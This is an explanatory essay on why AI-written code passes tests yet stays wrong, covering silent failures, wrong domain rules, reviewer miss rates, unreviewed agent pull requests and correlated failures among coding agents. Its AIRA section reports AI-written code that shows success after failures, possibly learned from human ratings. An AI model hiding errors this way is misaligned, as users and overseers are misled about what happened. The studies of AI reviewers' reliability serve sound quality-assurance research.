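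In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named such requirements and developed a general theory of them. They treat a run as a *trace*, the sequence of states that the program goes through. A program has an ordinary property, such as "no balance falls below zero", if each of its traces is acceptable on its own. A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on the program's whole set of traces, so whether a program satisfies it can depend on how its runs compare. Their examples include secrecy and service level agreements. A promise that the average response takes less than a second concerns all the runs together, because one slow response doesn't necessarily break it.

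A test can check a hyperproperty if it makes enough runs and compares them. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) sorts hyperproperties by how many traces someone has to consider at once. An ordinary property needs one, and the simple form of non-interference needs two. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) shows that, by one measure of information, proving that a program reveals more than q bits of a secret can take 2^q + 1 runs, which is three runs for a limit of one bit and 1,025 for a limit of ten. By another measure, no fixed number of runs is always enough.

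The simple condition can also wrongly reject programs that make random choices. For example, a program might add a random digit to a secret digit and print the last digit of the sum. The output reveals nothing, because all ten digits are equally likely whatever the secret is. But two runs with the same public input can print different digits, so the condition rejects the program. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) describes a more suitable condition: for any two runs r and s, some third run has the public inputs and outputs of r and the secret inputs of s. To refute this, a tester would have to show that some pair r and s has no such third run. No finite number of runs can show that, because the next run might be the missing one.

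If an edit only removes some of the things a program could do, every remaining run was possible before, so any ordinary property that held still holds. A hyperproperty can fail, though, and according to Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project*, a secure system can become insecure this way. For example, suppose a program answers 0 or 1 at random, whatever a secret bit is, and someone replaces the random choice with the secret bit itself. The program never does anything it couldn't do before, and every invariant that held in each run still holds, but its answer now reveals the secret.

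### Failures that look like success

In the next function, the person who calls it can't tell that anything went wrong:

```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.insert(order)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("could not save order")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

If the database is full, the customer sees a confirmation for an order the shop never saved. A test with a working database passes, and so does a test with a broken one if it checks only that the function returns `ok` without crashing. The code may look careful to a reader because it handles an error and logs a message.

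Parris (2026) argues in *AIRA* that AI systems write such code unusually often because of how companies train them. When people rate a model's programs, a crash looks worse than a poor result, so the model may learn to hide errors. Parris built a scanner with 15 checks, 13 of them automatic, for code that conceals failure. It looks for success messages after failed operations, exception handlers that swallow every error, and startup code that carries on after something has gone wrong. One check looks for writes that a program retries without an idempotency key, which is the fault in `pay`, but the scanner is weak at analysing code across files and might not recognise `debit` as a write.

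In the main comparison, Parris scanned 955 files from AI-written pull requests and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. These are the numbers of high-severity findings per file:

| Language | AI-attributed | Human |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| All three | 0.435 | 0.242 |

The overall ratio is 1.8. The largest gap was in exception handling, with 263 flagged cases in the AI files and 185 in the human files. The human files had more flagged cases for background tasks (96 against 80), and several other checks came out about even. This unevenness is somewhat reassuring, because a scanner biased against the style of AI code would probably have flagged the AI files more often on every check.

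The evidence doesn't establish everything the theory claims. The scanner counts patterns, some of which are harmless or intentional, as Parris acknowledges. Nobody measured how many flagged handlers would hide a real failure. The matching accounted for language and size but not for what the programs do, and a program that calls six other services has more errors to catch than one that formats dates. A few files can also shift the rates considerably. An earlier comparison of 300 files on each side found an overall ratio of 1.3 and practically no difference in Python. In that comparison, one human-written file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human-written TypeScript. The larger study took at most four files from each project, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

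The explanation from training remains a guess. Testing it would require comparing a model before and after training on human ratings, which Parris lists as future work. Parris also had a language model apply the same checks to individual files, and it passed two files that the scanner had failed, one on seven checks and the other on eight. Parris takes this as a sign that AI systems also overlook hidden failures when they review code. But the scanner may have raised false alarms, and there is no way to tell without a person judging each finding. AIRA gives decent evidence that AI-written files contain more broad exception handling than similar human-written ones, but it is still unclear whether they hide more actual failures.

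Smaller studies have found individual cases. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports 49 defects in five modules that control what AI agents may do, and lists 14 as silent failures. (It says four categories cover all 49, but its counts for them add up to 41.) In one module, an invalid date passed through the calculation without any error and produced a recall score of 1, which is harder to notice than a crash because 1 is an ordinary score.

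Checks can also fail silently. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which an audit stopped running and nothing reported a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result. If 80 of 100 checks pass and the other 20 never run, that method gives a pass rate of 100%. The project's operator, who said she didn't trust a test just because it passed, had particular failures recreated to see whether the tests would detect them.

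### The wrong rule, carried out correctly

Bonds pay interest at fixed dates, and someone who buys one between those dates owes the seller the interest that has built up so far. An agent might calculate it like this:

```python
def accrued_interest(principal, rate, start, end):
    days = (end - start).days
    return principal * rate * days / 365
```

For a million dollars at 5% from 15 January to 15 March 2026, the code counts 59 days and calculates $8,082.19 in interest. The agent writes a test that expects $8,082.19, and it passes. A reviewer can confirm the subtraction and check that the interest is zero for zero days and doubles when the principal doubles.

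But American corporate bonds usually follow a convention called 30/360, which treats every month as 30 days and every year as 360. Under that rule, 60 days have passed and the buyer owes $8,333.33. The function's result is $251.14 too low, yet nothing in the code looks like a mistake, and counting the real days even seems more accurate to someone outside the trade.

As with the leap-year function, the code and its tests share one misunderstanding, and more tests by the same author would repeat it. Even a formal proof would show only that the function follows the rule its author had in mind. Someone has to check that rule against a source outside the program, such as a person who works with bonds or a published example. The next section covers experiments in which researchers planted errors about such conventions in code to see whether reviewers would find them.

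Access rules go wrong in the same way. Duarte and colleagues distinguish missing checks from checks that are present but enforce the wrong role or protect the wrong resource. A scanner that looks for whether a check exists accepts the second kind, and so may a reviewer who goes down a list of routes ticking off those that have a check.

People who work with AI-written code seem to recognise the difficulty. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, most of whom found bugs in such code generally easy to identify, except for misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases. Respondents also found misunderstandings harder to repair than other bugs, because the code differed so much from what they had asked for that they had to prompt the model again or rewrite much of it by hand. Whoever wrote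 the bond function would have no reason to start such a repair, because they would not have noticed the misunderstanding.

### Which check would find each kind

| Kind of fault | Why tests miss it | Why a local check misses it | What would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something missing | Nobody wrote a test for the forgotten case | No line is wrong, and the rule may be enforced elsewhere | Going through every route or operation with a written list of what each must guarantee |
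| Old behaviour that other code relied on | The test data hides the difference, or no test runs the dependent code | The dependent code isn't in the diff | Reading all the callers, and comparing the old and new versions on realistic data |
| Poor speed | The results are correct and the test data is small | Each function does its own job correctly | Timing the program on growing amounts of data, with a reference program if there is one |
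| A race | The tests make one call at a time | The function is correct when it runs alone | Checking what each operation assumes about the others, and tests that force calls to overlap |
| A leak visible only across runs | Each run gives an acceptable result | Every invariant about single runs still holds | Pairs of runs that differ only in the secret, or an analysis of how information flows |
| An error that looks like success | The error never occurs in the tests, or they check only the reported status | Catching errors looks careful | Causing errors on purpose and checking what the program actually stored |
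| The wrong rule | The expected results follow the same wrong rule | The code agrees with its description | Someone who knows the field, or worked examples from an independent source |

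## How many faults human and AI reviewers catch by reading

In one of the few experiments to measure how many faults reviewers catch by reading, people found about half of the problems that researchers had put into small programs. In another, the best AI reviewer rejected just over half of a set of wrong changes that had passed their tests. The two figures aren't comparable, because the experiments counted different things as problems. Neither experiment measured the share of faults that people find when they read an agent's pull request, which is the figure a team would most want.

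### People reading small programs

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, put 48 problems into 12 short programs and had 29 developers with professional experience review them. The programs were Java and Python versions of six projects, including a stopwatch, a maze generator and a to-do list, and ranged from 75 to 528 lines. Reviewers could run the program and its tests. The researchers avoided problems that were too easy to spot, such as a bug that crashes the program. In one problem, a function that converts numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

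Developers who worked without AI help found a median of 50% of the problems. Their task was in some ways easier than reviewing a pull request in a large project, because they could see the whole program and needed no domain knowledge. However, a pull request reviewer may already know the project well.

About 14 of the 48 problems made a program do something wrong. The rest were problems like duplicated code, overlong functions and documentation that didn't match the code. The 50% figure therefore mostly reflects maintenance problems, and the experiment had too few functional faults to show whether people find them more or less often than maintenance problems.

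In another third of the reviews, the developers started from a review written by GPT-4. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the seeded problems on average, yet the developers' final reviews again contained a median of 50%. The developers kept most of GPT-4's comments and looked mainly at the places it had flagged. Across the same programs and number of reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers who worked alone. Their reviews were longer and raised more minor issues, but took just as long.

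GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would presumably give the developers a better list of problems. The better list still wouldn't help them find problems it leaves out if they look only at the code it mentions. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own comments.

### What reviewers comment on

Most problems that reviewers raise are about maintainability rather than whether the program works. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mäntylä and Lassenius, who found that 77% of the problems identified in reviews concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change later, and the other 23% concerned what the code does. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also concludes that most of the problems fixed during review are maintenance problems.

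The 23% is the share of reviewers' findings that were functional faults, so it doesn't measure how many functional faults they missed. Suppose a reviewer finds 10 maintenance problems and 3 functional faults, a split of 77% to 23%. The reviewer has missed no functional faults if the change contained only those 3, but has missed 27 if it contained 30. The figure does show that a long review thread with every comment resolved may contain very little checking of the program's behaviour.

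Things other than the code also affect reviewers' judgements, which makes those judgements less reliable. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly presented the author as either a junior or a very senior engineer. Reviewers rated identical code as slightly lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author was junior.

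Three of the four pieces of code contained seeded bugs. Some participants still left no comments on them, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study.

### Experiments on AI-written code

Few experiments have tested people on AI-written changes, and they mostly measure something other than how many faults people catch. Butler and colleagues also varied whether the commit message said that the author had used AI, which made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author. The paper doesn't report how many of the seeded bugs the engineers found. Nearly all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, so people less used to it might react differently.

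In Singh and colleagues' experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. But each participant accepted or rejected only one proposed revision, similar to the suggestions that GitHub lets a developer apply with a click, so the experiment can't show how well people would catch the faults that agents actually make, spread over several files.

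In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 participants checked and repaired code from GitHub Copilot, and the researchers told half of them where it came from. According to Rahman and colleagues, those who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better in some respects. This suggests that labelling AI-written code helps, at least for people who have to repair it.

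In the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by real AI agents. But the researchers used the maintainers' decisions as the standard, so the experiment can't show how many faults the maintainers missed.

Saying that you distrust AI-written code is also poor evidence that you read it carefully. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of practitioners gave AI-written pull requests a lower initial trust rating than human-written ones. But in a study reported by Saarland University (2025), programmers working with an AI assistant assumed that its code would work, and were more likely than pairs of human programmers to accept suggestions without examining them critically. The two studies covered different people, and writing code with an assistant is different from reviewing a finished change.

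### Pull requests with no recorded review

Reviewers can only catch faults in changes they read. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. GitHub showed no review by a person or an AI system for 61.4% of them, and only AI reviews for another 22.7%. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16% or so.

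These figures could understate or overstate how often people review changes. Duma and colleagues could not tell whether a maintainer who merged a change without commenting had read it. They also count remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. Of the comments that people wrote, 28% were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check.

The high share also seems to have more to do with the projects than with who wrote the code. Duma and colleagues made a separate comparison in projects for which they had both kinds of pull request:

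| Author of the pull request | No recorded review | A person visibly took part |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent (9,616 pull requests) | 28.9% | 30.1% |
| Human (5,574 pull requests) | 34.5% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, agents' changes got about as much visible human attention as people's changes. Subtracting these projects' agent pull requests from the total leaves 23,980 in other projects, 74% of which had no recorded review. Agarwal and colleagues also find a small gap between agents' and people's changes. They average over projects so that a few very busy ones don't dominate, and the average project merged 34.5% of its agent changes and 30.5% of its human changes without human review.

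Even when a person comments on a change, it may be the person who gave the agent its task. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this person is an independent reviewer if the agent is seen as the author, but is approving their own work if the agent is seen as only a tool. Under either view, the person can only catch faults they would notice, and someone who forgot to mention lost responses in the task may well forget them again in the review.

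*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged changes by AI agents. In 288 of them (79.1%), the researchers found no edits by the reviewer and no feedback followed by revision. A person had visibly intervened in 29 of 49 changes by Copilot but only 1 of 167 by OpenAI Codex. People may have asked Codex for corrections before opening the pull request, so the low count doesn't necessarily mean they read its work less carefully.

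### What a plausible appearance is worth

Reviewers who skim a change are relying largely on whether it looks right. How much this tells them depends on how often *wrong* changes look right too. In the usual notation, where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true,

odds after looking = odds before looking × P(looks right | correct) / P(looks right | wrong)

Statisticians call the fraction a *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence about which kind of change the reviewer is reading.

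Suppose that 80% of the changes reaching a reviewer are correct, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that 95% of correct changes look right. These numbers are made up, but they show how the result depends on the wrong changes:

| Share of wrong changes that look right | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a change which looks right is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 | 93% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 86% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 81% |
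| 95% | 1 | 80% |

In the first row, people who make mistakes also tend to write untidy code, so a tidy change is decent evidence of competence. In the last two rows, the author writes fluent code whether or not it has understood the problem, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from the code's fluency.

Looking wrong also becomes a weaker sign that a change is wrong. In the first row, 70% of wrong changes look wrong, compared with 5% of correct ones, so a wrong change is 14 times as likely to look wrong as a correct one. In the third row it is only twice as likely, and changes seldom look wrong at all.

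Nobody seems to have measured these probabilities for AI-written changes, so it isn't clear which row is closest to the truth. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. Agents' pull requests contained more redundant code than people's, because agents often wrote new code where they could have reused existing code. Yet reviewers' comments on them were more neutral or positive in tone. Huang takes this as a sign that reviewers miss redundancy in code that looks plausible. Reviewers who were just being polite or indifferent towards a machine could produce the same pattern, and redundant code isn't necessarily wrong.

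Tests probably also make a change's appearance a weaker sign of whether it is correct. CI has usually filtered out the versions that fail in obvious ways before a reviewer reads the change. Many of those would presumably have looked odd too, so the wrong changes that remain are the ones most likely to pass a quick look.

A reviewer can do much better by choosing a check that a wrong change would probably fail. The retry loop in `pay` looks tidy in both its faulty and its repaired form. The reviewer can tell them apart by asking what happens when the payment service subtracts the money and then loses the response, because only the faulty version charges the customer twice. This takes longer than a glance, and the reviewer has to think of the question.

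### Misjudging one's own understanding

A reviewer can read every line of a change and still wrongly believe they understand it. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that this risk is greater for someone reviewing an agent's change than for someone writing the code. Programmers who don't understand an unfamiliar system usually fail when they try to make a non-trivial change to it, and they learn from the failure that they need to understand more. When an agent's change already passes CI, the reviewer gets no such warning and can approve the change while only believing they understand it.

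That puts the burden on people's ability to judge their own knowledge, which Spinellis considers unreliable for several reasons:

- In the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, people with little skill overrate themselves, because they lack the same skill they would need to judge their performance. Spinellis infers that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty AI-written code.
- In the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The original study asked students about devices such as sewing machines, can openers and photocopiers.
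- *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust automated systems too much. People accept wrong suggestions from them, and are also less likely to notice problems that the system left unmentioned.

Spinellis adds that human programmers make many different kinds of mistakes, which a reviewer may catch by thinking differently, whereas language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is faulty.

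The psychological studies he draws on were not about reviewing code. He acknowledges this for explanatory depth, which he says "could well apply" to algorithms and software architecture. Extending the findings from sewing machines to software is reasonable, but it is still an inference. The comparison with programmers is also a bit too favourable to them, since people sometimes copy code they don't understand and find that it works.

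Automation bias has the best support from research on code. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers kept to the places GPT-4 had pointed out and found few seeded problems that it had missed. In the last third of the reviews, developers received a list of every seeded problem, presented as AI output, and kept nearly all of it. Their final reviews were about twice as complete as those written from scratch, but the developers were no more confident in them. Confidence in a review was therefore a poor guide to how complete it was. This is only weak evidence about self-assessment, because the developers had not found the extra problems themselves. I know of no comparable test of the Dunning-Kruger argument.

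Reviewers can supply the missing test themselves. They can write down what they expect the code to do in a difficult case, then run it and check. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they were more likely to rewrite part of the logic themselves when checking a complicated AI-written change than a human-written one. A reviewer who can't rewrite it has found a gap in their understanding that they might have missed by reading alone.

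### AI reviewers on 90 patches

Many teams now have a second AI system review each change. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang studied how well this works on changes that had already passed tests, in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Two of the three authors have an interest in the subject because they work on Trust My Bot, a tool for running coding agents that runs an AI review before every push. Their results, however, are not favorable to AI review.

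The researchers took 90 patches that agents had written for Django issues in SWE-bench Verified, all of which passed the benchmark's tests. They first labeled each patch correct or wrong using the stronger SWE-ABS tests, then checked every label against written rules. This check changed 11 labels, including some for patches that had failed only because a test required specific message wording that the issue never specified. The final count was 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

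Three Claude 5.5 models from Anthropic reviewed every patch at three effort levels, which control how much work a model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews. The reviewer had the issue, the whole repository and a shell for writing and running its own tests. It had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the tests used to label the patches. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

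| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
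| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

At its best, the AI reviewer had a miss rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of 6%. An acceptance from Opus at high effort has a likelihood ratio of about 2 (it accepted 94% of correct patches and 45% of wrong ones), so it is weak evidence that a patch is correct, though better than the patch looking plausible. A rejection is much stronger evidence, since Opus was nine or ten times as likely to reject a wrong patch as a correct one. That second ratio is uncertain because it depends on just two false alarms.

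More effort helped every model, though almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus did no separate reasoning before giving its verdict, and it accepted the patch every time. Twelve of those patches were correct, so accepting them helped keep its false alarm rate low without showing any skill at checking.

Opus costs far more than Haiku, but the two caught mostly the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort caught 29 of the 55 and Haiku at high effort caught 27, and 22 patches were caught by both.

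When the models rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that made it wrong (146 of 205 reviews across all nine settings). Nearly all the reviews that rejected a patch included an input with its result, or a command that the model had run. A developer can check such a claim in a minute or two. In 18 of the 27 false alarms, the reviewer had found a real defect that the official fix also has.

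The models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of these reviews the written feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. Opus at high effort did this for 14 of the 25 wrong patches it accepted. It rejected another 30, 22 of them for the right reason, so its reviews described the defect in 36 of the 55 wrong patches (65%). A team that looks only at the verdict would miss the defects described in accepting reviews. However, a team that reads the feedback may also have to check many concerns about correct patches, which the researchers didn't count.

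One explanation is that the models noticed the defect and reasonably decided that the issue didn't require anyone to fix it. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge, for each wrong patch, whether the issue asked for the behaviour that the stronger test checks:

| Did the issue require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Accepted by Opus at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 7 |
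| No | 32 | 17 |
| Not assessed (no test fails) | 3 | 0 |

So only 6 of the 55 clearly failed to do something the issue required, and Opus caught five of them. If the 32 in the "no" row are left out, Opus accepted 8 of the remaining 23, or 35%. This makes the AI reviewer look better, but the same model did both the reviewing and the sorting. It did the sorting after the results were in, and no person checked it. A requirement can also be real without appearing in the issue. For example, the shop's developer asked for payments that survive timeouts but never wrote that customers should pay only once.

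Opus's familiarity with the code may also have distorted the results. Given only the text of the issues, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines the text already contained, so it had probably seen many of these fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues where it could recall the whole fix, and 31% where it could recall only part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, or the well-known issues may have been harder. Either way, the rates could be different on a company's private code.

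The experiment covers one project, one family of models, one set of instructions and 55 wrong patches. The 95% interval for Opus's miss rate at high effort is about 33% to 58%. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time, it gave the same verdict on all of them, so repeating the reviews would probably not have caught many more wrong patches.

### Rules that the code doesn't contain

An AI reviewer can also fail because it doesn't know the rule the code should follow, as with the bond interest function in the previous section. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) describes three small experiments on this. Each used five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and each AI reviewer reviewed every function five times.

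The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one page count and a leap-year function without the century rule. Claude found all of them every time.

For the second, Zietsman chose bugs that are wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. At first the functions' descriptions stated the convention, so the reviewer only had to compare the code with its description. Zietsman then replaced the descriptions with neutral ones. Claude still found three of the bugs in every run, probably because the code alone was enough to suggest them. One of those functions divided by a fixed 365 days, which many programmers would question anyway. Claude found a fourth bug, about diluting a company's shares, in four of five runs.

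Claude never found the fifth fault, which was in a function that estimates an interest rate between two known ones. The function used linear interpolation, but the bond market uses log-linear. Halfway between 2% and 8%, linear interpolation gives 5% and log-linear gives 4%. In all five runs, Claude instead questioned whether the data was sorted, and said the calculation was correct.

The third experiment used new bugs and four AI reviewers:

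| Rule that the code breaks | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| When the "gas day" starts in energy trading | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

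The fuel bug amounts to this:

```python
reserve_minutes = {"jet": 45, "piston": 30}    # should be 30 and 45
```

Without the comment, nothing in that line suggests a mistake, and a reader might even expect a large jet to need the bigger reserve. In all five runs, Claude missed the bug and stated the swapped numbers as the official rule. A developer who asked it to explain the line would have become more certain that the code was right.

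Small clues in the code made a large difference to bug detection. The gas-day function originally had an unused `timedelta` import, which suggested that a time adjustment was missing. Amazon Q found the bug in all five runs with the import and in two runs without it.

These experiments are too small to estimate how often reviewers catch bugs. Five functions are only five cases, even if a model reviews each one many times, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the hypothesis that reviewers would miss them. The models date from early 2026 or before, and two of the four come from Anthropic. Zietsman also wrote examples with expected results for every function. Running them exposed every bug, but he wrote them knowing where the bugs were. The difference in results between textbook bugs and bugs involving trade conventions is still large enough to take seriously, and the mechanism is easy to understand.

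Newer models will know more published conventions, but they can't have learned a rule that exists only in one company's internal documents, such as how many days a customer has to return an order. Zietsman notes that no public experiment can properly test that case. A reviewer, human or AI, needs such a rule in writing next to the code.

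## Estimating how many faults get through all the checks

Suppose a team receives 600 AI-written changes that have passed their tests, and 100 of them are wrong. That is 16.7%, within the 15 to 20% range estimated from stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. An AI reviewer with the best rates from the previous section then checks all 600, missing 45% of the wrong changes and rejecting 6% of the correct ones.

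| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 470 | 30 | 500 |
| Wrong | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| All | 515 | 85 | 600 |

Before the review, 83.3% of the changes were correct. Among the accepted ones it is 470 out of 515, or about 91%. In general, if w is the share of wrong changes before the review, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate,

share correct among accepted = (1 − w)(1 − f) / [(1 − w)(1 − f) + w × m]

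The review roughly halves the share of wrong changes among those accepted, but it also sends back 30 correct ones. Without these false alarms, the share of accepted changes that are correct would barely differ, at 91.7%. To reach 99%, the reviewer would have to miss fewer than 5% of the wrong changes.

The answer also depends heavily on how good the author was. With the same reviewer:

| Wrong before the review | Correct among accepted changes |
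|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% |
| 16.7% | 91.3% |
| 30% | 83.0% |
| 50% | 67.6% |

So a team that knows only how often its reviewer catches faults can't tell how much to trust an accepted change. The miss rate is also uncertain, with an interval of 33% to 58%, so the 91% figure could be anywhere from 89% to 93% even if the other two inputs are exact.

The 45% fits this calculation because Shen and colleagues measured it on patches that had already passed tests. A miss rate measured on all faulty changes would probably be too low, since the tests would stop many of those changes anyway.

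### Why miss rates do not multiply

Take an invented example in which tests miss 20% of faults and review, applied to the same faults, misses 50%. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 10% survive. That would be right if the faults that slip past the tests were no harder for a reviewer than the rest. Suppose instead that half of the faults are easy and half are hard:

| Faults | Tests miss | Review misses | Both miss |
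|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard half | 38% | 90% | 34.2% |
| All | 20% | 50% | 17.2% |

The overall miss rates are still 20% and 50%, and the two checks are independent within each half, but 17% of the faults survive both. Out of 100 faults, 20 get past the tests, and 19 of those are hard. The reviewer therefore misses 86% of the faults that reach them, compared with 50% of all faults.

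The correction to the simple product is a covariance:

share surviving = (tests' miss rate × review's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive if both checks tend to miss the same faults. Here it is 0.18 × 0.40 = 0.072, because the miss rates for the two halves are 18 points either side of the tests' average and 40 points either side of the reviewer's.

The correlation can also be negative. If the reviewer missed 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, the overall rates would stay the same, but only 2.8% of the faults would survive. The overall rates alone are consistent with any survival rate from 0% to 20%. A reviewer who finds fewer faults can therefore be more useful than one who finds more, if the tests miss the faults they find.

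### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

The best-known evidence on this question comes from *N-version programming*, a scheme for running software rather than reviewing it. Separate people write several versions of a program, and the versions vote on each answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input, so the majority will nearly always be right. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions do fail independently.

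Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program reads simulated radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted 28th program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

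From the versions' failure probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, one can calculate how often two or more should fail together if they are independent:

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no version fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering data blog, puts the expected number at 127 inputs in the million. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

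Some programmers made the same mistakes. For example, the program has to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which it can do by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 degrees (if that point is at the end of the line) or 180 degrees (if it is in the middle). More than one programmer omitted the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault occurred in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one possible explanation, that compilers and tests tend to remove unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make.

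Voting did reduce failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a group of three. Someone who knew the individual failure rates and assumed the versions failed independently would have expected about 0.000001 for the group, which is too low by a factor of nearly 40.

Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students had attacked the experiment. The critics said that the students who wrote the programs had followed no proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that experiments at Avižienis's university had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered that the programmers had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs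 failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates.

They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults in the code. A vote gives the wrong result when versions fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults are different. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

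The critics could be right that a stricter process would reduce the overlap, but at the time nobody had shown it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one problem. In their reply, they also mention a later study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They think this is because people who write tests are likely to overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

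Butler and Finelli (1991) argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that a team can't confirm its checks are independent by watching them for a while if joint failures are rare. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Someone who took this as proof of independence would calculate a rate of 3 joint failures per 100 million hours, when the real rate is over 300 times higher. An experiment can refute independence in moderately reliable software, as Knight and Leveson's did, but can't establish it in very reliable software.

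### The same task given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined five agent tools and 23 models with three programming languages for a total of 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
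| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs were more reliable on the whole, but their failures coincided nearly four times as often as they would have if they were independent. One mistake accounts for much of this. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the one through all three has a radius of 13.

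Changing the model or the language didn't remove the overlap in failures. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of the pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

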